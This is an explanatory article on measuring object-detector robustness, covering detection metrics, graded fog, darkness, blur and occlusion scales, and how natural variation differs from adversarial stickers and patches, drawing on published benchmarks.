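# Testing object detectors under graded natural variation and adversarial attack on the same scenes

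## What is measured when a detector is tested under changing conditions and attack?

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers build detectors into driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and tools for reading medical scans. Two well-known families are YOLO, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then refines them.

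A detector that does well on clear daytime photographs can still miss a pedestrian who is in fog, behind a parked van, or carrying a printed pattern computed to prevent detection. Researchers tend to treat natural variation and deliberate attack as separate problems. For example, the survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts rain and fog under one heading and adversarial manipulation under another. To compare the two, a tester has to grade both in steps, apply both to the same scenes, score both in the same way, and find the step at which detection fails.

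### From a street image to a score

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes how most detectors process an image. The model first outputs a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, far more than there are objects, each with class scores and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression then deletes redundant boxes. In a photograph of a street with ten pedestrians, for example, it would reduce a dozen near-identical boxes around one pedestrian to one or two. Finally, the detector removes every box whose confidence score is below a threshold.

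The threshold that the user settles on is the operating point. At 0.5, the detector reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.55 and drops one with 0.45, although the model produced a box for both. (The score looks like a probability, but it need not behave like one. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance robot, explicitly declines to assume that detector scores are calibrated, i.e. that boxes with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time.)

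Human annotators have usually drawn a true box around each pedestrian beforehand. To decide whether a surviving box counts as a hit, the evaluation software computes intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. The predicted box is a hit under the common requirement of at least 0.5, but an error if the requirement is 0.75.

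Each pedestrian can count as found only once. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) sorts the boxes by confidence and matches them one to one with the apples, so a second box on the same apple is a false detection. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) also matches one to one, but optimises the pairing over all boxes at once. The difference is small, but a tester who used one rule for the fog images and another for the attacked images would be scoring the two sets differently.

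The matching leaves three counts: true positives (boxes that found an object), false positives (boxes that found nothing, or found it again) and false negatives (objects that no box found). There is no useful fourth count. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) explains that failing to detect an object that is not there has no significance, and an image has any number of places where no pedestrian stands. Plain accuracy, which needs that fourth count, therefore drops out, and two ratios take its place:

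- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real objects that the detector finds.
- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of accepted boxes that are right.

Suppose the street image shows ten pedestrians, and ten boxes pass the threshold. Eight boxes sit on pedestrians, one on a letterbox and one on a shadow. Recall is 8/10 because two pedestrians have no box, and precision is 8/10 because two boxes are wrong. The two figures are equal only because the number of missed pedestrians happens to match the number of false boxes. If the user raises the threshold until four boxes remain, and all four are correct, precision rises to 1.0 and recall falls to 0.4. Lowering the threshold typically raises recall and reduces precision.

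Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. The software lowers the confidence threshold one box at a time, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. The precision used at each recall is usually the highest that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. Suppose the detector outputs only the ten boxes. If the letterbox and the shadow have the lowest confidence, precision stays at 1.0 until recall reaches 0.8, and AP is 0.80. If they have the highest confidence, precision never exceeds 0.8, and AP is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In both cases, precision and recall are 0.8 when all ten boxes are accepted.

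Many benchmarks also average AP over ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards tightly drawn boxes. Strictly, mAP is the mean of AP over classes, but some benchmarks, including *RipBench* (2026), which tests the spotting of rip currents, use mAP for the average over IoU requirements.

AP is good for ranking detectors, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that it gives relatively little information on the absolute performance of a particular configuration. A detector in a car on the road runs in one such configuration, with one confidence threshold. Fog that lowered every confidence score by the same amount would not change AP, but it could push the scores for every pedestrian below that threshold. *RipBench* reports both AP and a score at one threshold per model, chosen on validation images and held fixed for the test images.

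### What separates a condition from an attack

Natural variation is a change in the scene or camera that is expected in use and not aimed at the detector, such as occlusion, darkness, fog or blur. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image or an object that an attacker has optimised to make the detector fail. The two differ in how the change is chosen. Appearance doesn't reliably distinguish them, since researchers have built attacks out of shadows, spots of light and leaves.

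Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. They wrote them for image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. For a classifier f, an image x and its true label y, robustness to common corruptions is

E over c drawn from C of P( f(c(x)) = y ).

Here C is a set of corruptions such as fog and blur, weighted by how often they occur in the world. One draws a corruption without regard to the classifier, applies it, and records how often the label is still right. Adversarial robustness is

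min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

An attack searches for the change δ, among all those smaller than a budget b, that hurts this classifier most. Testing under attack therefore seeks the classifier's minimum performance, while testing under natural variation estimates its average performance. The same definitions apply to a detector, with "the object is found" in place of "the label is right".

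The same sticker on a stop sign can be natural variation or an attack, depending on how its position is chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sticker fits in 100 positions and a detector misses the sign in 4 of them. If a child places the sticker at random, the detector finds the sign 96 times in 100 on average. An attacker who can try every position on the detector will pick one of the 4 that make it fail, so it never finds the sign. The child may also hit one of those positions by chance and produce a photograph identical to the attacker's, so the photograph alone can't show which test it came from. The tests differ in how they select images, and therefore in what a score over many images estimates.

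In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) carried out an attack of this kind using ordinary stickers with unaltered patterns, searching only over position and rotation. Their best result against face recognition models was a wrong identity for 81.78% of the test faces. When they tried every permitted position on 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, the successful positions were clustered for more than 96% of the faces on which the attack could succeed. An attacker who finds one successful position can therefore look for better ones nearby. They extended the method to traffic-sign detectors, where the attack succeeds outright if no output box overlaps the sign's original box by enough.

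In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) digitally added plain black or white rectangles to Street View images. They searched exhaustively for a single position that would fool the classifier on a stop, a yield and a merge sign alike, and nearly always found one. The evidence is limited to three signs and one classifier. Searching for the worst position also can't show how often a randomly placed rectangle would cause a misclassification.

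There is some evidence that random placement alone can expose a detector's blind spots. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an experiment in which synthetic objects were painted into street photographs at random places. The edited images were then given to Grounding DINO, a detector that takes its target as a text prompt. Whether it missed an object seemed to depend more on where the object was than on what it was, and the blind spots varied from scene to scene. Random placement hits these spots occasionally, while an attacker searches for them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports that, for a classifier, the choice of location remains crucial as a patch shrinks.

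Good average performance is therefore weak evidence about worst-case performance. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) shows the same gap in an early experiment on YOLOv2, used as a person detector. It placed either a patch of random noise or an optimised patch on images of people. The optimised patch hid the person in most cases and reduced detection far more than the noise did. The noise patch served as a matched control, a harmless alteration of the same size and in the same place. Without it, the whole effect could be attributed to covering part of the person.

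Under this definition, a tester who renders a thousand versions of fog and keeps the one that the detector under test handles worst is carrying out an attack, even if the fog looks natural.

### Levels and the response curve

Fog can range from a faint haze to fog too dense to see through, and an attack can range from a few altered pixels to a patch over half the body. A test therefore needs levels, which are steps on a declared scale of strength, with level zero as the unaltered scene. It also needs a shared scene, in which the objects, their positions and the camera stay the same while only the tested factor changes. The response curve plots detection performance against level, and the drop level is the level at which performance falls below a criterion stated in advance.

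Suppose a graph plots recall at a fixed threshold against level for two invented detectors. Detector A's recall stays almost flat up to level 2 and then drops sharply, while detector B's declines from the start.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, detector A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Recall, detector B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

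On ordinary test images, which are level zero, the detectors tie at 0.90. Their averages over levels 1 to 5 tie as well, at 0.548. Now draw a horizontal line at a recall of 0.75 as the criterion: B drops at level 2 and A at level 3. Move the line down to 0.55 and the order flips, with A dropping at level 3 and B at level 4. (Hence "stated in advance". A tester who picks the criterion after seeing the curves can pick the winner.)

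Hendrycks and Dietterich developed most of this method for classifiers. They applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the same set of photographs and measured the error at each level. They then added up the five errors and divided the total by that of an older network. The resulting score makes networks easy to rank, but it doesn't show where the error curve bends as severity increases.

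A detector's score on ordinary images can't stand in for the curve, because it probably helps predict which detectors will do better under corruption but doesn't show the level at which any of them stops working. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) has the broadest data, covering 61 detectors under image corruptions and generic pixel-level attacks. Detectors with a higher mAP on clean images strongly tended to do better under corruption too. Yet at the middle level of severity, every detector scored very low on its worst corruption, including those with the best clean scores. For attacks, the paper concludes that clean mAP and mAP under attack are not correlated, although one passage describes a weak positive correlation. It concedes that attacks designed for detectors might give a different result.

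Scores from different image sets are also hard to compare, because one set may be harder than the other before any fog or attack is added. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 on foggy photographs and 0.60 on attacked ones, and its recall on the unaltered versions was 0.95 and 0.62. The fog lowered recall by 0.15 and the attack by only 0.02, although the attacked set has the lower score. The starting scores might differ because the foggy set shows pedestrians close up and the attacked set shows them far away, and detectors generally do better on larger objects. Subtracting the starting score, or dividing by it, corrects only part of the problem, because a detector that barely finds a distant pedestrian in clear air may miss that pedestrian in fog where it would still find a nearby one.

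The true boxes can also differ between collections. In the surveillance-camera experiment, the researchers used the detector's own output on the unpatched images as the true boxes, which guaranteed it a perfect score without a patch. It would almost certainly not have scored perfectly against boxes drawn by human annotators. When both tests use the same scene and the same true boxes, the fog curve and the attack curve start from the same point at level zero, and differences in the pedestrians' distance or the annotators' habits cannot explain a gap between the curves at higher levels.

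## How are lighting, weather and blur graded?

To plot a response curve for fog, testers first have to define each level of fog. They can number a series of settings in the software that adds the fog, measure the fog's effect on the image, such as lost contrast, or state a physical quantity, such as the share of light that gets through.

The choice of scale determines how useful a reported failure level is to other people. A result such as "detection fails at level 3" is useful only to people who have the same software, whereas an operator can use a light meter to check whether a scene has lost the three stops of light at which detection fails.

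### Software settings

Many robustness tests use the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, a collection of altered photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich made to test classifiers. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression. Each corruption has its own parameters, and its five levels are settings that look progressively worse. The levels have no common unit across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so fog at level 3 and brightness at level 3 are not equally hard.

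The software generates a new random cloud texture for each photograph and lays it over the image as fog. It has no information about distance, so a pedestrian at 5 metres gets as much fog as one at 100 metres.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the scheme to detectors. They adapted the software to images of any size and used it on three standard datasets, including COCO (everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes). The altered versions are called COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. A Faster R-CNN detector scored an AP of 36.3 on the original COCO images and 36.4 on Cityscapes. Averaged over all corruptions and levels, its AP fell by half on COCO-C, to 18.2, and by two thirds on Cityscapes-C, to 12.2, although the corruption settings were the same. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

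### What a setting does to the image

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such settings agree with one another. It sorts 59 image degradations from three software sources by cause and visible effect. The cause is the stage at which the damage arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or data transfer. Cause and effect are classified separately because different causes can have similar effects. For example, an out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and a smoothing filter can produce similar-looking blur, but the first depends on focus and distance, the second on movement and exposure time, and the third on none of these. A detector that copes with one kind of blur may fail on another.

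They then measured how much each level changed COCO images, using three standard measures. PSNR compares the changed image with the original pixel by pixel, in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images.

Two of the software sources offer a "Gaussian Blur" with levels 1 to 5, but the levels differ in strength. In the source that comes from research on perceived image quality, level 1 leaves the image unchanged and level 3 gives a PSNR of 27.4 decibels. The ImageNet-C version is about as strong at level 1, with a PSNR of 27.5 decibels. A comparison of "blur at level 3" across two papers may therefore set a mild blur against a heavy one. The scales differ because image-quality researchers space their levels so that people notice each step, while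 designers of robustness tests want to stress a model.

The levels are also uneven within ImageNet-C. Fog lowers PSNR by 1.0 decibel between levels 1 and 2, but by only 0.1 between levels 3 and 4. Frost is milder at level 4 than at level 3 by this measure, and changing colour saturation leaves the image closer to the original at level 3 than at level 1, by LPIPS and, just barely, by SSIM. A detector's curve over such levels can flatten or bend upwards because of the scale, even if the detector responds to frost or colour in the same way throughout.

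The software that Becker and colleagues released can space the levels evenly in one of the measures, but two distortions that score nearly the same on one measure can differ widely on another. At level 5, the two Gaussian blurs have nearly equal PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 decibels), while the reported loss of SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. Becker and colleagues therefore use the figures to describe the image, not to predict how hard it is for a detector.

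Michaelis and colleagues tested the prediction in 2019. Faster R-CNN tended to keep more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more (r = 0.45), the opposite of what was predicted. Fog and brightness shift nearly every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, while impulse noise greatly impairs detection by turning a few scattered pixels into coloured specks. SSIM did better, with a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction, but this accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

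### Fog in physical units

The usual optical model of fog, smoke and haze gives the brightness of each pixel as

I = Jt + A(1 − t).

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, from 1 in clear air to 0 in fog that hides everything. A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. I is the brightness the camera records.

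Suppose a pedestrian's coat has brightness 0.2, the wall behind it 0.6, and the fog 0.8. At t = 0.7, the coat becomes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 and the wall 0.66. At t = 0.25, they become 0.65 and 0.75. Both surfaces get closer to the colour of the fog, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28 and then to 0.10. For a given fog colour, the transmission t is the fraction of the original contrast between coat and wall that remains.

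Transmission is an awkward scale because the transmissions of successive stretches of fog multiply. If 100 metres of fog lets through half the light, 200 metres lets through a quarter. Optical depths, defined as τ = −ln t where t is transmission, add instead, so doubling the distance or the density of the fog doubles the optical depth. Transmissions of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.25 correspond to optical depths of 0.36, 0.80 and 1.39.

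In even fog, the optical depth is τ = βd, where d is the distance to the object and β is the attenuation coefficient, which depends only on the fog. Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to Cityscapes at three levels, with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. These correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres, using one of the weather services' definitions of visibility, the distance at which light falls to 5% of its original intensity. Stating the levels as visibilities makes them comparable with fog produced by other software. When Michaelis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN on the dataset, its AP fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. The AP of a second copy, also trained on versions of the images restyled as paintings, fell from 36.3 in clear air to 26.2 in the thickest fog.

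The formula needs a distance for every pixel, and Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built a set of 20 corruptions around such distances. Their fog thickens with distance. Their defocus blur keeps either the near or the far part of the scene sharp, and their motion blur smears nearby objects more than distant ones. They also vary how much of an object is hidden behind another, which needs a separate scale. For photographs without depth measurements, such as those in COCO, they estimated depth with a neural network and found the results good enough for most purposes. Most of their experiments test models that estimate depth and surface direction, so the results are weak evidence about detectors.

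Kar and colleagues based the strength of each level on ImageNet-C. For example, they adjusted their motion blur until its average SSIM at each level matched that of the ImageNet-C version. This makes the two collections comparable, but it also means that their levels have whatever spacing ImageNet-C used. Since the software exposes its parameters, a tester can ignore the five levels and set β directly.

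Because the fog model accounts for distance, pedestrians in the same fog can differ in how hard they are to detect. At β = 0.02, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 82% of the original contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. A tester who records each pedestrian's distance d can therefore plot recall against βd, the optical depth between the camera and that pedestrian, as well as against β.

### Darkness in stops

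Photographers measure light in stops, and losing one stop halves the light. If a fraction g of the light remains (the gain), the loss is −log₂ g stops, so gains of 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045 are losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops.

The gain has to multiply the amount of light, but an ordinary image file stores a compressed value, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, because the eye is more sensitive to differences among dark tones. To simulate a gain of 0.13, the software has to undo the compression, multiply by 0.13 and compress again, which turns a stored value of 200 into 79. If a tester multiplies the stored value directly, it becomes 26, and the simulated loss is 6.5 stops instead of the labelled 2.9.

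Less light also means more noise relative to the signal. The number of photons reaching the sensor varies at random, and the sensor's electronics add their own error. Darkening a photograph without adding noise makes an easier test than a photograph taken in the dark, because brightening it recovers almost everything. The definition of each low-light level should therefore include the noise settings as well as the number of stops.

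### Nine disaster conditions in aerial images

The preprint *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests how well Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR detect missing people in drone photographs. It applies nine corruptions, modelled on floods, wildfires, storms and collapsed buildings, at three levels each. It uses two image collections, HERIDAL and SARD. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high altitude, with 337 people in 101 large test images. SARD, photographed from lower down, shows actors posing as casualties, with 1,097 people in 862 smaller test images. Including the unaltered images, each detector has 28 conditions on each collection, which makes 168 in all.

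Each detector used the same confidence threshold in every condition, the one that worked best for it on unaltered validation images. This matches a flight in which the operator sets the threshold beforehand and doesn't change it.

They also declared, for each corruption, an image statistic that must move in one direction from level to level. Low light must reduce mean luminance, and smoke must reduce RMS contrast, which is the spread of brightness values across the image. A program measures the statistic on 20 fixed HERIDAL images at every level and checks that the average moves the right way. Eight of the nine corruptions pass. The exception is rain, which has no usable statistic because the streaks add edges to the image while the haze between them removes edges. Its levels are defined by the number of streaks per megapixel instead. The check guarantees only the order of the averages, so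 the statistic can still move the wrong way on a single image.

YOLOv11 on SARD had a recall of 0.891 without any corruption. Its recall under each of the nine shows how differently three ordered levels can behave:

| Corruption | Quantity that orders the levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Streaks per megapixel | 0.893 | 0.882 | 0.855 |
| Sun glare on water | Share of saturated pixels | 0.859 | 0.809 | 0.666 |
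| Standing water | Share of image covered | 0.861 | 0.744 | 0.495 |
| Motion blur | Edge strength | 0.792 | 0.613 | 0.478 |
| Smoke | RMS contrast | 0.810 | 0.667 | 0.391 |
| Muddy water | RMS contrast | 0.796 | 0.575 | 0.191 |
| Firelight | Ratio of red to blue | 0.688 | 0.310 | 0.099 |
| Dust | RMS contrast | 0.674 | 0.273 | 0.058 |
| Low light | Mean luminance | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

Recall does not measure false detections. Under the strongest glare on SARD, Faster R-CNN's false detections rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513.

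Low light was by far the worst condition on SARD. The levels are the gains of 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045 from the conversion above, with noise and a slight blue tint added. Each cell gives recall on HERIDAL and then on SARD:

| Stops lost | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.745 / 0.879 | 0.769 / 0.891 | 0.792 / 0.888 |
| 1.60 | 0.451 / 0.419 | 0.047 / 0.184 | 0.000 / 0.260 |
| 2.94 | 0.110 / 0.077 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.000 / 0.013 |
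| 4.47 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

At the darkest level, no detector found anyone in either collection. A lower threshold would have helped very little, since mAP, which takes all thresholds into account, was at most 0.010. Two more copies of YOLOv11, trained from different random starting points, also scored zero on SARD, so the failure was not specific to one training run.

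The people may have been invisible at the darkest level, in which case the zero recall would reflect the images and not the detectors. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe a loss of 4.47 stops as a dim dusk exposure. After they trained the SARD detectors further on images at the two milder levels, recall at the darkest level rose from zero to 0.121 for Faster R-CNN, 0.188 for YOLOv11 and 0.059 for RT-DETR, so the images still held enough information to detect at least some of the people. We don't know how many a human observer would have found.

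They also gave the original YOLOv11 300 real photographs taken by drones at dusk or at night. It found 2 of 759 people, and the retrained version found 4. This agrees with the synthetic result, but it can't be put down to darkness alone. The photographs show lit city streets, which look quite unlike SARD's scenes, and there was no daytime set from the same source to show how much of the failure was due to the change of scene. (Whether simulated levels carry over to real conditions is a larger question than 300 photographs can settle.)

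### Equal contrast, unequal difficulty

Images with similar RMS contrast can differ greatly in how hard they are for a detector, as smoke and dust in AegisBench show. Both use the scattering model, and at level 3 they have similar RMS contrast (0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust) and optical depth (1.39 and 1.43). Yet YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people on SARD through smoke and 5.8% through dust.

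The contrast figures above come from HERIDAL and the recall figures from SARD, but recall was also lower in dust than in smoke on HERIDAL, where YOLOv11 scored 0.407 in smoke and 0.104 in dust. Dust was worse than smoke in all 18 combinations of detector, collection and level, although the size of the gap varied. For Faster R-CNN on HERIDAL, recall was 0.148 in smoke and 0.098 in dust.

The simulated dust differs from the smoke in three ways. It is brown instead of grey, its density varies more from patch to patch, and it includes coarse grain, as if from particles near the lens. RMS contrast is a single number for the whole image and reflects little of this. Vinaykumar and Kamasani didn't separate the three differences, so it's unclear which of them the detectors are reacting to. They propose swapping the two colours while holding everything else fixed. Matching a level of smoke to a level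 of dust by contrast does not make them equally hard for a detector. Matching by optical depth alone can't either, because the airlight A and the spatial pattern of the transmission t in I = Jt + A(1 − t) can still differ.

### Blur in relation to the object

AegisBench scales the length of its motion blur with the size of the image. At level 3, the blur is 100 pixels long on a HERIDAL image, which is 4,000 pixels wide, and 16 pixels long on a SARD image, which is 640 pixels wide. Most people in both collections have boxes with an area between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, so the blur is longer than nearly all of these people in HERIDAL but only a fraction of a person's length in SARD.

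Recall falls as the blur gets longer in pixels. At level 3, the three detectors kept recall of 0.329 to 0.478 on SARD and at most 0.003 on HERIDAL. Even at level 1, HERIDAL's blur is 36 pixels long, more than twice SARD's at level 3, and recall was already between 0.003 and 0.107. The same reversal appears with rain, whose streaks also scale with the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against attributing the reversal to altitude, and they haven't yet run the comparison with blur scaled to the size of the person.

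Blur should be measured as a share of the object's size so that a given level means the same thing in two collections. If a camera moves sideways by 10 centimetres while the shutter is open, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall smears by about 6% of their height at any distance, because the smear and the pedestrian shrink together. If the camera rotates instead, every point smears by about the same number of pixels, so the smear is a larger share of a distant pedestrian's height. The tester therefore has to say which movement the blur represents, as Becker and colleagues' separation of cause from appearance would suggest.

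### Choosing the range and the spacing

A severity scale can show where a detector's recall falls below a criterion only if that point lies within the scale. With a criterion of 0.75, all three levels of rain on SARD are too mild, because YOLOv11's recall never falls below it. Low light cuts recall from 0.891 to 0.184 in one step, so recall could cross 0.75 anywhere between no loss of light and a loss of 1.60 stops. The lowest level should be weak enough that it barely affects a good detector, and a small trial on images kept out of the final test is usually enough to find such a level.

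The upper end of the scale is harder to set. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to two collections of infrared images. It reports results at level 5 for LLVIP, which comes from surveillance cameras, but at level 2 for FLIR, which comes from a camera on a car. The FLIR images are smaller and had already been JPEG-compressed, so level 5 degraded them too much. With reduced contrast, a retrained Faster R-CNN scored an AP of 0.0 on LLVIP and 75.5 on FLIR, but this gap is weak evidence of a difference between the collections because the levels are three steps apart.

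Medeiros and colleagues stop the scale earlier on images that are already poor, which makes sense, but they based the limit partly on how badly the detectors did. Cutting off the levels where detectors fail may also remove the drop level. It is safer to set the limit by whether people can still see the objects. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust the internal representations of vision models, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object altogether. A tester of detectors could show the altered images to a few people and end the scale at the level where they can no longer find most of the objects. If the system has to work in worse conditions, the scale should continue, with a note that the limit is now the camera.

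Becker and colleagues tried to extend the scales beyond level 5 in equal steps of measured strength, but many effects had already reached the software's strongest setting. Applying an effect twice makes it stronger, though they advise reporting such results separately because they no longer belong to the original scale.

The steps between the two ends should be even in a stated unit. I would use stops for light, optical depth for fog and a share of object size for blur. Levels can be in the right order but unevenly spaced. Under AegisBench's glare, the share of saturated pixels rises from 0.012 to 0.018 and then to 0.190, so the second step is about 26 times the first. Steps that grow in one unit can also shrink in another. The low-light images lose 1.34 stops from level 1 to 2 and 1.53 stops from level 2 to 3, while their mean luminance falls by 0.082 and then by only 0.036.

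Testers can locate the drop more precisely with more levels. Half-stop steps from 0 to 5 give 11 levels, including zero, and would place the low-light drop within an interval of half a stop, compared with 1.60 stops in AegisBench. If that takes too much computing, a tester can run every second level first, then run the skipped level between the two where the curve crosses the criterion.

The random parts of an effect should stay the same from level to level. AegisBench derives its random numbers from the image, the corruption and the level, which makes the results reproducible but gives the same scene a different pattern of smoke, or a different direction of blur, at each level. Leaving out the level would keep the pattern or direction fixed and change only the strength of the effect. If the detector then missed a pedestrian at level 3, the cause could not be that the smoke had moved to cover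 them.

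## How is occlusion graded?

The usual scale for occlusion is the occluded fraction, the share of an object that something else hides. This scale suits occlusion because a parked van completely hides some parts of a pedestrian and leaves the rest as clear as before, whereas fog weakens the pedestrian's whole image.

A tester computes it from two masks, i.e. sets of pixels. The full-object mask contains every pixel that the pedestrian would cover if nothing stood in front, and the visible mask contains only those that the camera can see:

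occluded fraction = 1 − (area of visible mask / area of full-object mask).

If the full mask has 6,000 pixels and the visible mask 3,600, the pedestrian is 1 − 3,600/6,000 = 40% hidden. Some papers leave out the "1 −". *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), which presents a dataset of pedestrians in city streets, calls visible area divided by full area the "occlusion ratio", and *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) does the same with masks. Anyone who copies either formula as printed will record a pedestrian who is 10% hidden as 90% hidden.

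The full mask is hard to get from a photograph because the hidden part isn't in it. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues had annotators of the Caltech Pedestrian dataset draw one box around the visible part of a pedestrian and another around their estimate of the whole body. They used the areas of these boxes in place of masks. This is quick, but if a lamp post covers the middle of a pedestrian, the visible box is as large as the full one, so the computed occluded fraction is zero. For 11% of occluded pedestrians, no box could represent the visible region, for example because the occluder was diagonal.

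CityPersons can also overstate occlusion. The width of its full box is always 0.41 times the height, while its visible box fits the person tightly. A fully visible pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 30 wide therefore gets a full box 41 pixels wide and counts as 27% occluded.

Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues grade occlusion by body parts instead of boxes. A program locates 17 points on the body, such as shoulders and knees, and checks which are visible. Each body part contributes a fixed percentage, adapted from a rule doctors use to estimate the extent of burns: 9% for the head, 18% for each half of the torso, 9% for each arm and 18% for each leg. On 200 images with pasted occluders, this estimate was closer to the pixel fraction than the estimate from CityPersons' boxes. The estimate changes in steps of at least 4.5%, though, so masks are better where a tester has them.

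### What the dataset labels mean

Most detection datasets sort objects into a few bands of occlusion. KITTI, Caltech Pedestrian, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons contain street scenes recorded from vehicles. *CrowdHuman* (2018) contains crowds, and OccludedPASCAL3D+ contains vehicles and other rigid objects with occluders pasted over them.

| Dataset | Basis of the label | Bands, by share hidden |
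|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Annotator's judgement | Fully visible; partly occluded; largely occluded; unknown |
| Caltech Pedestrian | Visible and full boxes | Partial 1–35%; heavy 35–80%; full over 80% |
| CityPersons | Visible and full boxes | Reasonable 0–35%; heavy from 35%, with varying upper limits |
| CrowdHuman | Visible and full boxes | Bare up to 30%; partial 30–70%; heavy over 70% |
| EuroCity Persons | Annotator's estimate | Low 10–40%; moderate 40–80%; strong over 80% |
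| OccludedPASCAL3D+ | Area of the object | L0 0%; L1 20–40%; L2 40–60%; L3 60–80% |

A pedestrian who is 38% hidden therefore counts as heavily occluded in Caltech Pedestrian and CityPersons, as partially occluded in CrowdHuman, and as having low occlusion in EuroCity Persons.

The definition of "heavy" occlusion also varies between papers that use CityPersons. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues give the range as 35–75% hidden. *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) uses 35–80%, and *Beta R-CNN* (2022) uses 35–100%. The widest range includes almost invisible pedestrians that the other two exclude, and this alone may lower a detector's score.

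KITTI has no percentages at all. TensorFlow's documentation lists the four labels as codes 0 to 3. The official benchmark, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, then combines them with limits on box height and on truncation, which is the share of an object that lies outside the image:

- Easy: at least 40 pixels high, fully visible, at most 15% truncated.
- Moderate: at least 25 pixels high, at most partly occluded, at most 30% truncated.
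- Hard: at least 25 pixels high, at most "difficult to see", at most 50% truncated.

The moderate level adds objects that are smaller, more hidden and more truncated than those in the easy level, so a lower score on moderate can't be attributed to occlusion.

### Detection against the occluded fraction

On KITTI, the detector used in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average against 13.2, which would make them look about a fifth smaller, so size may explain some of the gap. Results for only two levels of occlusion also can't show where between them detection starts to fail.

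An older experiment grades occlusion in finer steps. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, collected 820 pedestrians in 724 images and sorted them into ten bands, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden. Some of the occlusion was real and some was pasted in. They ran seven detectors trained on COCO on these images. The share of pedestrians found generally began to fall significantly once more than half the body was hidden, although for RetinaNet the drop began at about 30%.

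SSD and SSDlite still found nearly all pedestrians at up to 60% occlusion, but with roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. In one example, SSD output 84 boxes and gave the correct one a confidence of about 0.2, while Faster R-CNN gave its correct box 0.88. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, SSD would have missed that pedestrian. The occluded fraction at which a detector fails therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

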